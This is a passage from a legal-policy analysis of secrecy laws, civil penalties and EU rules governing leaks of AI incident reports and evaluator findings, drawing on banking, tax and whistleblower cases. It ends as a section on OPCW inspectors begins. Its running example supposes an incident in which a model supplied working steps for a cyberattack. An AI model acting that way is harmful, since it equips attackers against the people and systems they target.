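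Both offences required the information to be property or a thing of value. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2019. The Supreme Court then ordered it to reconsider, after ruling in another case that interference with a government's regulatory decisions is not property fraud. By then the Justice Department had conceded the point. In December 2022 the appeals court decided by two votes to one that the plans were not property, because the agency is a regulator and does not sell its plans. The leak had disrupted the timing of a regulatory decision but had not deprived the government of an asset.

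The ruling leaves a gap for AI regulators. Suppose an official tips off an investor that the Commerce Department is about to order a developer to stop using a model. The order would be the government's own plan, like Medicare's rates. The Trade Secrets Act might not apply, since the tip reveals little about the company's processes. Insider-trading law might apply if the investor traded, but it would not cover a tip to a newspaper.

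The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a company's confidential business information is property. Deceiving a regulator to obtain a developer's training method could therefore still be fraud after *Blaszczak*, even though leaking the regulator's own plans is not fraud.

### A rule that follows the information

British financial law avoids many of these gaps. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 covers information about anyone's business or affairs that a financial regulator received for its work. It binds the regulator's current and former staff, the experts they instruct, and "any person obtaining the information directly or indirectly" from them. Disclosure requires the consent of whoever supplied the information and of the person it concerns. Breaking the rule is a crime under section 352, punishable by up to two years in prison.

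If a similar rule covered AI incident reports, it would bind the second agency's official as soon as the copy arrived, and it would bind the journalist too. Disclosure would require consent from both the developer and the company that suffered the attack, since the report concerns the affairs of both. Separate regulations would let the regulator share the report with other authorities.

The British rule does not cover information that is already lawfully public, or summaries from which nobody could identify a particular person or firm. Someone who passes on confidential information has a defence if they had no reason to suspect it was confidential and took all reasonable care.

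The rule has also made the regulator look protective of the firms it supervises. The Financial Conduct Authority declined to publish a consultancy's full report on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in difficulty, citing restrictions on what it could disclose. Details leaked to the BBC in 2017. In February 2018 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, protected by parliamentary privilege, obtained and published the report, which the bank's customers had waited years to read.

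### Who escapes

The table shows how the offences apply to the five leakers. The Irish column applies if the report has reached an Irish regulator and the offences are in force. The British column shows what would happen if Parliament extended the financial rule to AI.

| Leaker | Irish AI Act (up to 5 years) | US Trade Secrets Act (up to 1 year) | UK financial rule (up to 2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
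| Developer's employee | Probably not | No | No, for what the employee learned at work |
| Outside evaluator | Only if it works for a regulator or has a role under the EU's rules | Only on a formal exchange posting to an agency | Only if the regulator instructed it or gave it the report |
| Regulator's official | Yes | Federal officials only | Yes |
| Second agency's official | Depends on how the report was shared | Federal officials only | Yes |
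| Journalist | Probably not | No | Yes, on the wording |

In the running example, the developer hired the evaluator, so neither the Irish nor the American offences would cover a leak by the evaluator. If an Irish regulator had hired the same people to check the same finding, they could face five years in prison for leaking it. The difference reflects who can negotiate much more than how much damage the leak would do, since a developer can write its own contract with an evaluator but has no say in whom a regulator employs.

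The Irish result for the second agency depends on a clause under which, when one regulator shares information through a co-operation agreement, the secrecy law that bound the sender also binds the recipient. New York, California and Illinois have no similar clause. The Irish list of bodies that may sign these agreements includes the police, the tax authority and bodies that protect fundamental rights, but no cyber-defence agency. The minister can add one and should do so before the first serious incident, because a cyber-defence agency has the greatest need for a report about a cyberattack but the least certain duty to keep it secret.

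Ireland's Official Secrets Act 1963 also forbids anyone to pass on official information without authority. It covers information that is confidential or "expressed to be" so, and the drafters of the AI statute probably took their formula from that phrase. The Act could apply to the second agency's official and even to the journalist. In 1995 prosecutors used it against the Irish Independent over an article based on a confidential police document.

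Developers' employees can still be prosecuted for some leaks. In the United States, a person who steals a trade secret intending to benefit someone other than its owner economically can get up to ten years in prison. Stealing one to help a foreign government carries a longer maximum sentence. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. An employee who took a training method to a rival would probably meet the economic-benefit test, while one who told a reporter that managers had ignored a warning probably would not.

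### Categories of information or proof of harm

For the Irish, Korean, American and British offences, a prosecutor must show that the information was of a protected kind, but not that its release hurt anyone. The alternative is to require proof that the leak caused damage, was likely to, or was meant to.

Allan Kessing, an Australian customs officer, had worked on internal reports about crime and weak security at Sydney Airport. In 2005 the newspaper The Australian published their findings, and the government ordered a review and then spent more than A$200 million on airport security. In 2007 a jury convicted Kessing of leaking the reports, under a law that punished officials for disclosing anything they had a duty to keep secret. He denied being the source and received a nine-month suspended sentence. Under a harm test, prosecutors would also have had to prove that publication had made airports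 less safe.

The Australian Law Reform Commission argued for a harm test in its 2009 report, *Secrecy Laws and Open Government in Australia*. It counted 506 secrecy provisions in 176 pieces of legislation, most of them criminal. The commission thought that officials who broke secrecy rules should normally face workplace discipline, and that the criminal law should be for leaks that damaged essential public interests, such as national security, criminal investigations and people's physical safety. It accepted that some categories of information, such as tax records, could be protected without proof of harm. People hand over tax records on the understanding that they will stay confidential, and any leak weakens that trust.

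In 2018, Parliament replaced the law used against Kessing but followed only some of the commission's advice. Some of the new offences require harm. Others still punish the release of information with a security classification, or the breach of any legal duty of secrecy. A government review in 2023 found more than 500 specific secrecy offences in force. The government agreed to remove criminal liability from 168 of them and to replace the broad offence of breaching a duty with a narrower one. Parliament has since postponed the expiry of the broad offence more than once while the government prepared its replacement.

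In 2024 Jake Blight, then Australia's independent monitor of national security laws, recommended that a security classification should no longer be enough to make a disclosure a crime. He objected that officials classify documents under a policy the government can change without asking parliament. This objection applies more strongly to the Irish Act, which lets a regulator declare a whole class of information confidential without needing a policy.

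The Law Commission for England and Wales reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2020. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, prosecutors must prove damage for many kinds of leak by officials. The commission recommended dropping that requirement, because proving damage in court can mean revealing more secrets. Prosecutors would instead have to prove what the official knew or believed about the risk of damage. The commission wanted to keep the damage test for people outside government, such as journalists.

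Both bodies have a point, and which approach is stronger depends on what the AI incident report contains. For prompts, unrepaired flaws and victims' names, a short list of categories is the better choice. To prove that leaked prompts could help an attacker, a prosecutor would have to present evidence that they work, and a public trial is a poor place for that. A regulator would also struggle to reassure developers if leaking their unrepaired flaws were a crime only when somebody had exploited them.

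The Irish definition covers the finding itself, which mostly helps defenders, whenever it is commercially sensitive or the regulator has declared it confidential. Under a harm test, the prosecutor would have to explain to a court why people were better off not knowing it. The drawback is that an official would have to guess how a jury would later see the disclosure. But under the Irish Act the official has to make a similar guess about what counts as a "reasonable excuse", with less protection if the guess is wrong.

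### How often anyone goes to court

Prosecutions are rare. The Law Commission found fewer than one a year under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989. *Wallington* is one of the few appeal rulings on a conviction under the Trade Secrets Act, which covers the whole federal workforce. No conviction under section 673 appears to have been reported. The Irish and Korean offences are too new to have a record of prosecutions.

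Tax secrecy is the main exception in the United States. Its offence is drafted more thoroughly than the others, covering federal employees, state officials and contractors and protecting a well-defined kind of record. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service, gave Donald Trump's tax returns to The New York Times and data on thousands of wealthy Americans to ProPublica, a news organisation. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and received the maximum sentence of five years in prison. The Trade Secrets Act would probably not have applied to him, because he was not a government employee.

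Natalie Edwards, a US Treasury official, was also convicted after giving BuzzFeed News confidential reports in which banks had flagged suspicious payments. She was sentenced in 2021 to six months in prison for conspiring to disclose them. In both cases investigators could trace the leak through computer records of who had downloaded what. An official who describes an AI incident by phone leaves much less evidence.

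Publicity discourages prosecutions as well as lawsuits. An agency can also usually dismiss an official faster than a prosecutor can convict one, and dismissal does not require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

An offence can deter leaks even if few people are prosecuted. No statistics count the officials who never leak because they fear prison, or those who say nothing when a warning would have been lawful. The Royal Bank of Scotland report suggests leaks happen even under a broad offence. Nobody has measured how many other reports such offences have kept inside regulators, or how many of those the public needed to see.

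## What can fines, bans and lost licences add?

A regulator with civil powers can act on a leak without waiting for a criminal conviction. It may fine a company or a person, bar someone from an industry, or withdraw the licence an auditor needs to work. American bank supervisors have used fines and bans against people who leaked or exploited their reports. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke the licences of some AI auditors that break their obligations.

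### Why a regulator may choose a civil penalty

A violation is easier to prove in a civil penalty case than in a criminal one, which matters because the evidence of a leak is often thin. American prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while an agency seeking a fine usually has to show only that the violation more likely happened than not.

Civil penalties also work well against companies. The Trade Secrets Act punishes an official who reveals a developer's secrets but not the rival that uses them. A civil rule can cover both the official and the rival. The regulator can also attach conditions to the fine, such as staff training.

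Companies often settle quickly because a long fight with the regulator that supervises them may cost more than the fine. Individuals whose careers are at stake have more reason to contest the case, so these penalties can lose their advantage of speed.

### Working out the amount

Most penalty laws set a maximum amount per act, per day or per record. Suppose an employee of an outside evaluator recklessly puts 40 incident reports in an online folder that anyone can open. The evaluator finds out but leaves the folder open for 45 days. None of the American AI texts clearly imposes a fine on an evaluator for this, but three older American rules supply rates. The amounts below leave out later increases for inflation.

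| Unit | Borrowed from | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each act of disclosure | Patient safety information | 1 × $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |
| Each day | Bank penalties for reckless conduct, 2014 rate | 45 × $37,500 | Up to $1,687,500 |
| Each record | Health privacy | 40 × $50,000 = $2 million, reduced by a yearly cap | $1.5 million |

Depending on whether the fine is counted per day, per record or per act, the largest total for the same leak is almost 170 times the smallest. A daily rate gives the evaluator a reason to close a shared folder, but it counts a leak by telephone as only one day. A rate per record can punish someone heavily for forwarding a single spreadsheet, while a rate per act sets the same fine whether that act leaks one report or forty.

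The minimum penalty for each violation also rises with blame under the health privacy rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. If the evaluator could not reasonably have known about the folder, the minimum would be $100 a record, or $4,000. If it had been reckless but had closed the folder within 30 days, the minimum would be $10,000 a record, or $400,000. Since 2019 the health department has applied a lower yearly cap of $250,000 to that category, so closing the folder promptly could save the evaluator $1.25 million.

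Disclosing one report of an unrepaired flaw can do more damage than disclosing forty routine ones, and no unit for counting violations reflects that difference. Bank regulators must therefore also consider the gravity of the violation and the person's good faith, past record and ability to pay.

### Goldman Sachs and the New York Fed's documents

American bank examiners write confidential reports and give each bank a rating that can determine whether it may buy another bank. These reports would be valuable to anyone who advises banks on mergers, such as the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

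In July 2014 Goldman hired Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank. According to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*, Jason Gross, a friend still at the New York Fed, sent him about 35 documents on about 20 occasions. Goldman put Bansal on the team advising a bank he had recently examined, although the New York Fed had sent Goldman a notice restricting such work. Goldman's outside lawyers had concluded that the notice barred only direct contact with the bank.

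Bansal shared some of the documents with Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director. One email described an attached draft as "highly confidential", and passages from the draft ended up in a presentation to another bank, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021). In September, the night before examiners met the first bank, Bansal told Jiampietro that part of its rating would not improve. Three days later Bansal emailed confidential documents to a Goldman partner, who recognised what they were and alerted the firm's compliance staff. Goldman fired both men on 3 October and reported the matter to the authorities.

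| Who | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Paid New York State $50 million in 2015 and gave up certain new consulting work for three years; paid the Federal Reserve $36.3 million in 2016 |
| Rohit Bansal | Pleaded guilty; two years' probation, 300 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine; barred from banking and securities firms |
| Jason Gross | Convicted; one year's probation; barred from banking |
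| Joseph Jiampietro | The Federal Reserve sought $337,500 and a ban; he accepted the ban in 2022 |

Goldman's two fines came to $86.3 million, less than its average daily revenue in 2015. It may have been hurt more by a three-year ban on taking new consulting engagements that required New York's banking regulator to authorise the release of confidential information. The Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist* also required it to monitor employees' emails, train staff every year and never rehire people it had dismissed over the illegal conduct. The Board lifted the order in November 2021.

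For the individuals, the bans were much harsher than the fines. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein, who sentenced Bansal, called his motive "selfish" but thought the documents were on the whole "innocuous", according to Wealth Professional's *Two years' probation after man's reputation was "trashed on the internet"*. Bansal still lost the career he had taken them to advance. Gross's ban was automatic, because American law excludes people convicted of crimes of dishonesty from banking unless a regulator consents. *Criminal Conviction* (Greene, 2016), a letter to him from the New York Fed, warned that breaking the ban could bring up to five years in prison or fines of up to $1 million a day.

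Prosecutors might find such a case harder today. Gross and Bansal were convicted of taking government property, and the appeals court in *Blaszczak* later refused to apply that kind of charge to Medicare's unpublished plans. A court might treat examination reports differently. Without a conviction, though, there would be no automatic ban, and the Federal Reserve would have to seek one through its own procedure, as it did against Jiampietro.

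That procedure took more than five and a half years. The Board opened the case in August 2016, and an administrative judge, who hears cases for agencies, recommended a decision the next year. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lucia v. SEC* that another agency had appointed its judges improperly. The Board then cancelled the recommendation and started again. In December 2021 a new judge found that some of Jiampietro's conduct was improper, but wanted a hearing on how far he was to blame. Jiampietro accepted the ban four months later, and the Federal Reserve Board's (2022) announcement did not mention a fine. New York settled with Goldman only 13 months after the firm dismissed him.

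Agencies may face further delays since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to impose fines for fraud, because the accused had a right to a jury. Whether that reasoning extends to fines for breaking a secrecy rule is uncertain. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem for its fines on developers by requiring the government to seek them in court.

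The judge rejected Jiampietro's argument that the secrecy rule covered only information that the Federal Reserve had itself released to someone. On that reading, someone who found an examination report on a train could use it freely. The rule forbids "any person in possession" of protected information to use or disclose it without permission. But the Board can fine or ban only banks and people connected with them, so it could not use those powers against a journalist holding the same report.

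### The patient safety penalty

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 encourages American hospitals and doctors to report medical errors voluntarily to specialist organisations that analyse them. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *How to File a Patient Safety Confidentiality Complaint* explains that the Act makes those reports and analyses confidential. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies a patient, a provider or the person who reported the error can be fined.

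The rule applies to the leaker and sometimes to the employer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Basis for a civil money penalty* (2014), an organisation is liable for an employee who was acting within the scope of the job. A hospital could therefore have to pay if its press officer recklessly released a report to defend its reputation. If a nurse secretly gave the report to a newspaper, the nurse could have to pay but the hospital probably would not. Bansal's case resembles the press officer's because he used the documents to win business for Goldman.

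No penalty for such a disclosure appears to be on public record since the rule took effect in 2009, though the health department (HHS) does not publish a count. Its Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, seeks voluntary compliance before it considers a fine. That policy cannot fully explain the lack of recorded penalties, because the same office had fined or settled with organisations in more than 150 health privacy cases by late 2024.

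Hospitals may leak little because the reports describe their own mistakes. People may also fail to complain, because a patient who reads about an error in a newspaper can't easily tell that it came from a protected report. Recklessness is also harder to prove than the loss of a laptop full of patient records. It is therefore unclear from the record whether the fine deters leaks or whether hardly anyone thinks about it.

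### Taking away an auditor's licence

New York has punished consultants by cutting off the information they need. In 2013 Deloitte's financial advisory arm agreed to pay $10 million and stay out of consulting work at state-regulated banks for a year, partly because it had given a client confidential reports about other banks. Two years later the state accused Promontory Financial Group, a consulting firm, of falling short of its standards for consultants and threatened to cut off the firm's access to confidential supervisory information. About two weeks after the threat, Promontory agreed to pay $15 million and give up new work that required such information for six months (Orrick, *Financial Consulting Firm Agrees to Pay $15 Million to Resolve NYDFS Investigation*, 2015).

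The FRONTIER Act would create a similar threat for its licensed auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to write rules listing the findings that require a licence to be revoked, including that the auditor "has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5".

Section 5 lets a developer impose confidentiality terms on an auditor, provided they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but it does not expressly require the auditor to keep secrets. The best evidence that breaking those terms would count against the licence is the subcontractor clause, which lists "confidentiality requirements" among the auditor's obligations. Breaking a term that went further than section 5 allows, such as one that hid every unfavourable finding, might not count against the licence.

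Subcontractors would have the same duties as the auditor for the work they do. If a small laboratory tested a model's knowledge of biology for a licensed auditor and then leaked the prompts, it would break the Act. But the laboratory has no licence to lose, and the fines in section 5 apply to developers. The auditor remains fully responsible for the assessment, so it could lose its own licence over the laboratory's leak. It therefore has reason to choose subcontractors carefully and write penalties for leaks into their contracts.

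Licensed auditors would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by the models they assess, as long as they held the licence at the time of the assessment. An auditor that lost its licence would lose its current clients, could not take on new assessments, and would have no such immunity if it advised developers in some other role.

The threat of losing a licence would be less credible if only a few firms held one. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice over documents about its client Enron, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG, another of the five, $50 million but left it free to audit. KPMG's senior staff had used stolen lists of the audits that a regulator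 planned to inspect, much as a developer might use leaked test questions, and its auditors had cheated in training exams.

An Under Secretary with two or three licensed AI auditors would face the same difficulty, because revoking one licence could leave a developer with nobody to do the assessment the Act requires. If the rules required revocation for every breach, officials might avoid finding minor ones. The bill allows rules on corrective action, so the Under Secretary could require better security after a careless leak and reserve revocation for deliberate or repeated ones. A temporary ban on new clients, like New York's, would also be easier to use than permanent exclusion.

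Revoking the firm's licence would deter its managers more than the researcher who leaks. The researcher could resign and join another auditor, because the bill has no equivalent of the banking bans. Such a ban would be harder to enforce in AI than in banking, because nobody licenses individual AI researchers and many employers are abroad. In the running example, the developer hired the outside evaluator to check one finding, which is not a licensed assessment, so the evaluator would have no licence to lose. The other four possible leakers would have none either.

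### Fines on agencies and small evaluators

Fining a government agency for an official's leak makes little sense. If the second agency's official gave the incident report to a newspaper and a regulator fined the agency, taxpayers would pay the fine and the Treasury would usually receive it. The agency would have less to spend on its work, and the official would pay nothing.

Britain's data protection regulator has tried to limit the harm that fines do to public bodies' budgets by reducing them. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet that accidentally included details of all 9,483 of its officers and staff, some of whom feared attack by paramilitary groups. The regulator fined the force £750,000 in 2024 and said the fine would otherwise have been £5.6 million. A smaller fine protects the police budget but also weakens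 the warning to managers. When an official leaks information deliberately, dismissal or a personal penalty is more direct because it punishes the person responsible.

A fine that is trivial for a developer can also be ruinous for an evaluator. Suppose Congress applied the FRONTIER Act's maximum for developers, $1 million a day, to an evaluator that left reports exposed for 12 days. The $12 million fine would be about a sixth of the commitments that METR raised in six months. Under the bill, a developer is "very large" only if its revenue over the previous three years exceeded $5 billion, so the same fine would be less than a quarter of one per cent of that revenue. Evaluators might refuse to hold sensitive documents as a result, and developers would then face less scrutiny.

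Bank regulators must consider ability to pay when setting fines, which helps. But a fine reduced to suit a nonprofit may be too small to deter a careless evaluator, even if the evaluator's leak exposes a hospital to attack. For evaluators with few assets, losing access to confidential material is probably a better sanction than a fine.

### When an organisation polices its staff too hard

An organisation that can be fined for a leak has good reason to watch its employees. After the Goldman penalty, Grande (2016) wrote in *Goldman's $36M Fine Turns Data Security Scrutiny Inward* that financial firms needed to guard against internal risks as well as outside attackers. The Federal Reserve had required Goldman to monitor email because the firm had failed to notice confidential documents passing through its systems. At an AI developer, similar monitoring would also show which engineers had written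 to a regulator or an outside evaluator. Two people whom OpenAI dismissed already believe they lost their jobs for communicating with evaluators, though OpenAI disputes this.

Fines can also discourage contact between regulators. In January 2024 the Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China about $2.4 million for disclosing confidential supervisory information. New York fined the bank another $30 million, according to Sidley's *Federal and State Regulators Fine Foreign Bank for Unauthorized Disclosure* (2024), though the state's order also covered failures in the bank's controls against money laundering. Reuters reported that an employee had given the information to a foreign regulator. American supervisors had reason to object, since they cannot control what a foreign authority does with their reports. But if an AI developer risked a fine whenever an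 engineer described an incident to a foreign safety institute, its lawyers would probably forbid staff any contact with such institutes.

Fines for silencing staff would discourage developers from doing so, but a developer might still decide that a leak is the more visible offence. A secrecy law could reduce the pressure to silence staff by naming the authorities that employees may always contact. It could also fine an organisation only for careless storage or for leaks that served its own business, so that a developer would not be fined just because one employee had gone to a newspaper.

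## Who answers for a leak from the EU AI Office or an international inspectorate?

An official at the EU's AI Office who leaks an incident report risks being dismissed and perhaps losing part of their pension, but is much less likely to go to prison. The Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which cannot prosecute anyone and whose staff have some immunity from national courts. International inspectorates can likewise dismiss an inspector, but only a country can put one on trial.

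### What Article 78 protects

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Article 78 of the EU AI Act governs how the Office handles those reports. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the Office among the main changes, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 78 kept its original wording.

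The article binds the Commission, national regulators, "notified bodies" (private firms that certify AI systems) and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must keep confidential what they obtain in their work, in order to protect five interests in particular:

- intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
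- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The protection for business information has an exception, taken from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, for journalism and for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and use their powers. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it.

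Article 78 of the AI Act requires people to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law" but sets no penalty of its own, so the consequences of a leak depend on which law applies. Irish officials can face up to five years in prison. In Germany, an official who reveals a business secret faces up to one year, and the offence expressly covers European officials.

### How a report moves around the EU

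Under the July amendment, serious incident reports for some high-risk AI systems go to the AI Office. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the regulator in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based, which for many American developers is Ireland. A national regulator that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the Office for it, and the Office must answer within 30 days. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents.

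Article 78 applies to the recipient in each of these cases, so the second agency's official in the running example would be bound by secrecy if the agency received the report under the Act.

Officials bound by secrecy still know what they have read. In the European Court of Justice's *Case C-36/92 P* (1994), a Dutch electricity company had refused to give the Commission a gas contract. The Commission would have passed it to the Dutch government, which part-owned another gas supplier. The Court held that national authorities had to keep such documents secret, but accepted that this might not protect the company enough. If a company objected, the Commission had to decide whether the document could go to the national authorities, and then had to give the company time to challenge that decision. A developer could try the same argument under the AI Act if a government that received its reports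 was also funding a competitor.

### Fines for companies and discipline for officials

The Act's fines apply to "operators", such as developers and the businesses that use their systems, and to notified bodies. A notified body must have procedures to keep its staff from leaking, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it does not. Since July the AI Office can also charge operators it supervises up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day they withhold information it has formally demanded, but these provisions do not penalise an official who leaks such information.

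Officials are instead subject to Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids members of EU institutions and committees, officials and other staff from disclosing information covered by "professional secrecy", even after they leave. In a 2006 competition case involving an Austrian bank, an EU court held that the term covers information if only a limited number of people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interests at stake objectively deserve protection. The court added that a company fined for breaking competition law had no interest deserving protection in hiding the details of what it had done.

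The finding in the running example, that a model supplied working steps for a cyberattack, might therefore not count as a professional secret if the developer had broken the Act. Article 17 of the Staff Regulations, the employment rules for EU officials, would still cover it, because it forbids staff to disclose without permission any information they received in the line of duty, unless it is already public. Penalties range from a written warning to dismissal with a temporary cut in pension, and an official guilty of serious misconduct may have to compensate the EU for the damage. Staff who report wrongdoing through approved channels have some protection.

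The Commission used these powers in December 1998, when it suspended Paul van Buitenen, an auditor, on half pay after he gave a member of the European Parliament documents about fraud and favouritism. His information contributed to the resignation of the entire Commission three months later, but he still received a reprimand.

### Immunity and outside experts

EU staff cannot face proceedings in national courts for acts performed in their official capacity, and this immunity continues after they leave. The Commission must waive the immunity if it considers that a waiver would not harm the EU's interests. In 2016 it waived the immunity of Giovanni Kessler, the head of its anti-fraud office, so that Belgian prosecutors could investigate the recording of a telephone call.

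Prosecutors could pursue some leaks without a waiver of immunity. The European Court of Justice held in 2021, in a case about the governor of Latvia's central bank, that they may proceed where the conduct was manifestly outside the person's official duties. Selling an incident report to a rival developer would surely meet that test. An official who revealed too much to a reporter at an authorised briefing would have a better claim to immunity.

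The AI Office also relies on people who are not EU officials. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, 60 independent experts advise it and alert it to systemic risks. The Act requires them to keep what they learn confidential. Springlex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025) bars experts from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. This may exclude some of the people who know most about testing models, because their organisations have contracts with developers. The July amendment also lets the Office appoint outside auditors, and requires it to share their findings with national authorities.

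| Who leaks the report | Immunity from national courts | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office official | For official acts, unless the Commission waives it | Discipline; prosecution only if national law has a suitable offence |
| Scientific panel expert | Probably none | Loss of the position; prosecution on the same condition |
| Auditor hired by the Office | Probably none | Loss of the contract and a claim for damages; prosecution on the same condition |
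| Irish regulator's official with a copy | None | Up to five years in prison |

A Commission official and an Irish official could leak the same document and face very different penalties. A developer that cares about secrecy may prefer to deal with the Irish authorities, but under the Act it cannot always choose which authority it deals with.

### The Commission's liability to Stanley Adams

People harmed by a leak can also claim compensation from the EU itself. The leading case concerns Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In February 1973 he wrote to the Commission to report that Roche was breaking competition law in the vitamin market, and asked it not to connect his name with the matter. He later sent copies of internal documents, left the company and moved to Italy.

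According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Adams v Commission* (1985), officials investigating Roche gave its subsidiaries copies of some of those documents in October 1974, after removing marks that they thought might reveal the source. On 8 November Roche's lawyer visited the Commission and said that Swiss law made it a crime to pass business secrets abroad. He suggested that Roche would not press for a prosecution if the Commission named its informant. The Commission refused, but did not try to tell Adams about the visit. Roche worked out from the copies that Adams was the main suspect and complained to the Swiss prosecutor.

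The Swiss police arrested Adams on 31 December as he crossed the border with his family. They held him in solitary confinement and questioned his wife, who killed herself in January. He was released on bail in March 1975. In 1976 a Basel court convicted him in his absence of economic espionage and gave him a one-year suspended sentence. Three weeks earlier the Commission had fined Roche for the practices he had reported.

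The Court held that the treaty's rule on professional secrecy, the forerunner of Article 339, covered information from individuals as well as companies. Adams had not given up his anonymity by leaving Roche or by offering to testify in court. The judges thought it imprudent to hand over the copies without consulting him, but held the Commission liable because it had not warned him after the lawyer's visit. They also held that he had not sued too late, because he had learned of the visit only from the Commission's written defence.

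The Court then halved his damages because Adams had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him, had not asked how it would use them, and had gone back to Switzerland without making enquiries. Fabri (2012), in *The Price of Whistle blowing*, called the reduction "outrageous", arguing that an informant had no right to follow a confidential investigation and so could hardly be at fault for not following it. That argument is convincing about the investigation, but the Court had a stronger point about the documents, since Adams was much better placed than the Commission to know who at Roche had received them.

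The Commission was slow to compensate Adams. It had refunded his bail and paid his lawyers, and it made him a voluntary payment of £25,000 in 1980, according to Hansard (1984). Eight months after the judgment it had still not made him an offer, according to Hansard's *Mr Stanley Adams* (1986). One account that Fabri quotes puts the eventual settlement at £200,000, about 40 per cent of his total costs.

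Later awards have been smaller. In 2008 an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €56,000 to two former officials, partly because its anti-fraud office had leaked information to the press about its investigation of them. In 2011 an Italian manufacturer, Idromacchine, won €20,000 after the Commission named it in a published decision as the supplier of substandard tanks. A developer could cite these cases when suing over a leaked report, but awards this small would not compensate it for a lost contract.

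An AI company could probably identify an informant more easily than Roche did, because its systems may record who opened each file. Removing names and stamps would not protect the informant if only six people had seen the document. After *Adams*, the AI Office has good reason to ask informants who else has a copy of a document before showing it to the developer.

### Does Article 78 let companies hide?

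Ian Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that Article 78 protects companies too well. He says regulators can seek only what is "strictly necessary", a term the Act does not define, while a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence. Regulators may then have to litigate before they see anything. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a secrecy claim, after which regulators would see the material in a secure setting.

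*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a credit-scoring company's refusal to explain an automated decision. The European Court of Justice held that a company cannot decide for itself whether a trade secret justifies withholding information. It must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests involved.

Gauci quotes Article 78 as stating that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words are not in the article. The article supports a similar idea less directly, by listing effective implementation among the interests that secrecy is meant to protect and, in paragraph 4, preserving the authorities' right to exchange information and issue warnings. It also gives companies no right to refuse a request, though a company could still delay an investigation by invoking the "strictly necessary" test, which limits what regulators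 may ask for.

The July amendment, which came a year after Gauci wrote, makes delay more expensive for companies that the AI Office supervises. The Office can impose daily penalties and order companies to keep documents and explain their systems. When a company under investigation wants to see the Office's file, it negotiates terms with the Office that protect other firms' secrets. If they cannot agree, the Office sets the terms. The Office must also publish its decisions on breaches, including the companies' names and any penalties, while taking account of legitimate claims to confidentiality. Gauci's criticism now applies more strongly to national regulators, which would still benefit from a deadline for justifying claims of secrecy.

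### Sharing between AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, and a leak in one country could expose what another had learned in confidence. Article 78 lets the Commission and EU governments share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. Neither Britain's AISI nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a regulator. Read literally, the clause would not let the Commission send either institute an incident report, even with an agreement in place, though the Commission could still issue a warning under Article 78(4).

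The institutes have partly avoided the problem. For its first joint test, in 2024, their international network chose a version of Meta's Llama whose weights were already public. The British and American institutes also tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI together that year, but the developers had agreed to give both institutes access, so neither had to pass on a secret without the owner's knowledge.

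Reports about accidents are harder to share this way, because the institute that receives one may need to warn others before the developer agrees. British law would protect such a report better if it came from a foreign government. Under section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, a British official who damagingly discloses confidential information obtained from another state commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The prosecution can use the information's confidentiality as evidence of likely damage. Section 3 would usually not apply if the developer sent the same report straight to AISI.

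### Inspectors who look for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the most detailed rules on leaks by international inspectors. Its inspectors visit chemical factories in dozens of countries. Companies feared that inspectors would take away manufacturing secrets, so the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes a Confidentiality Annex.

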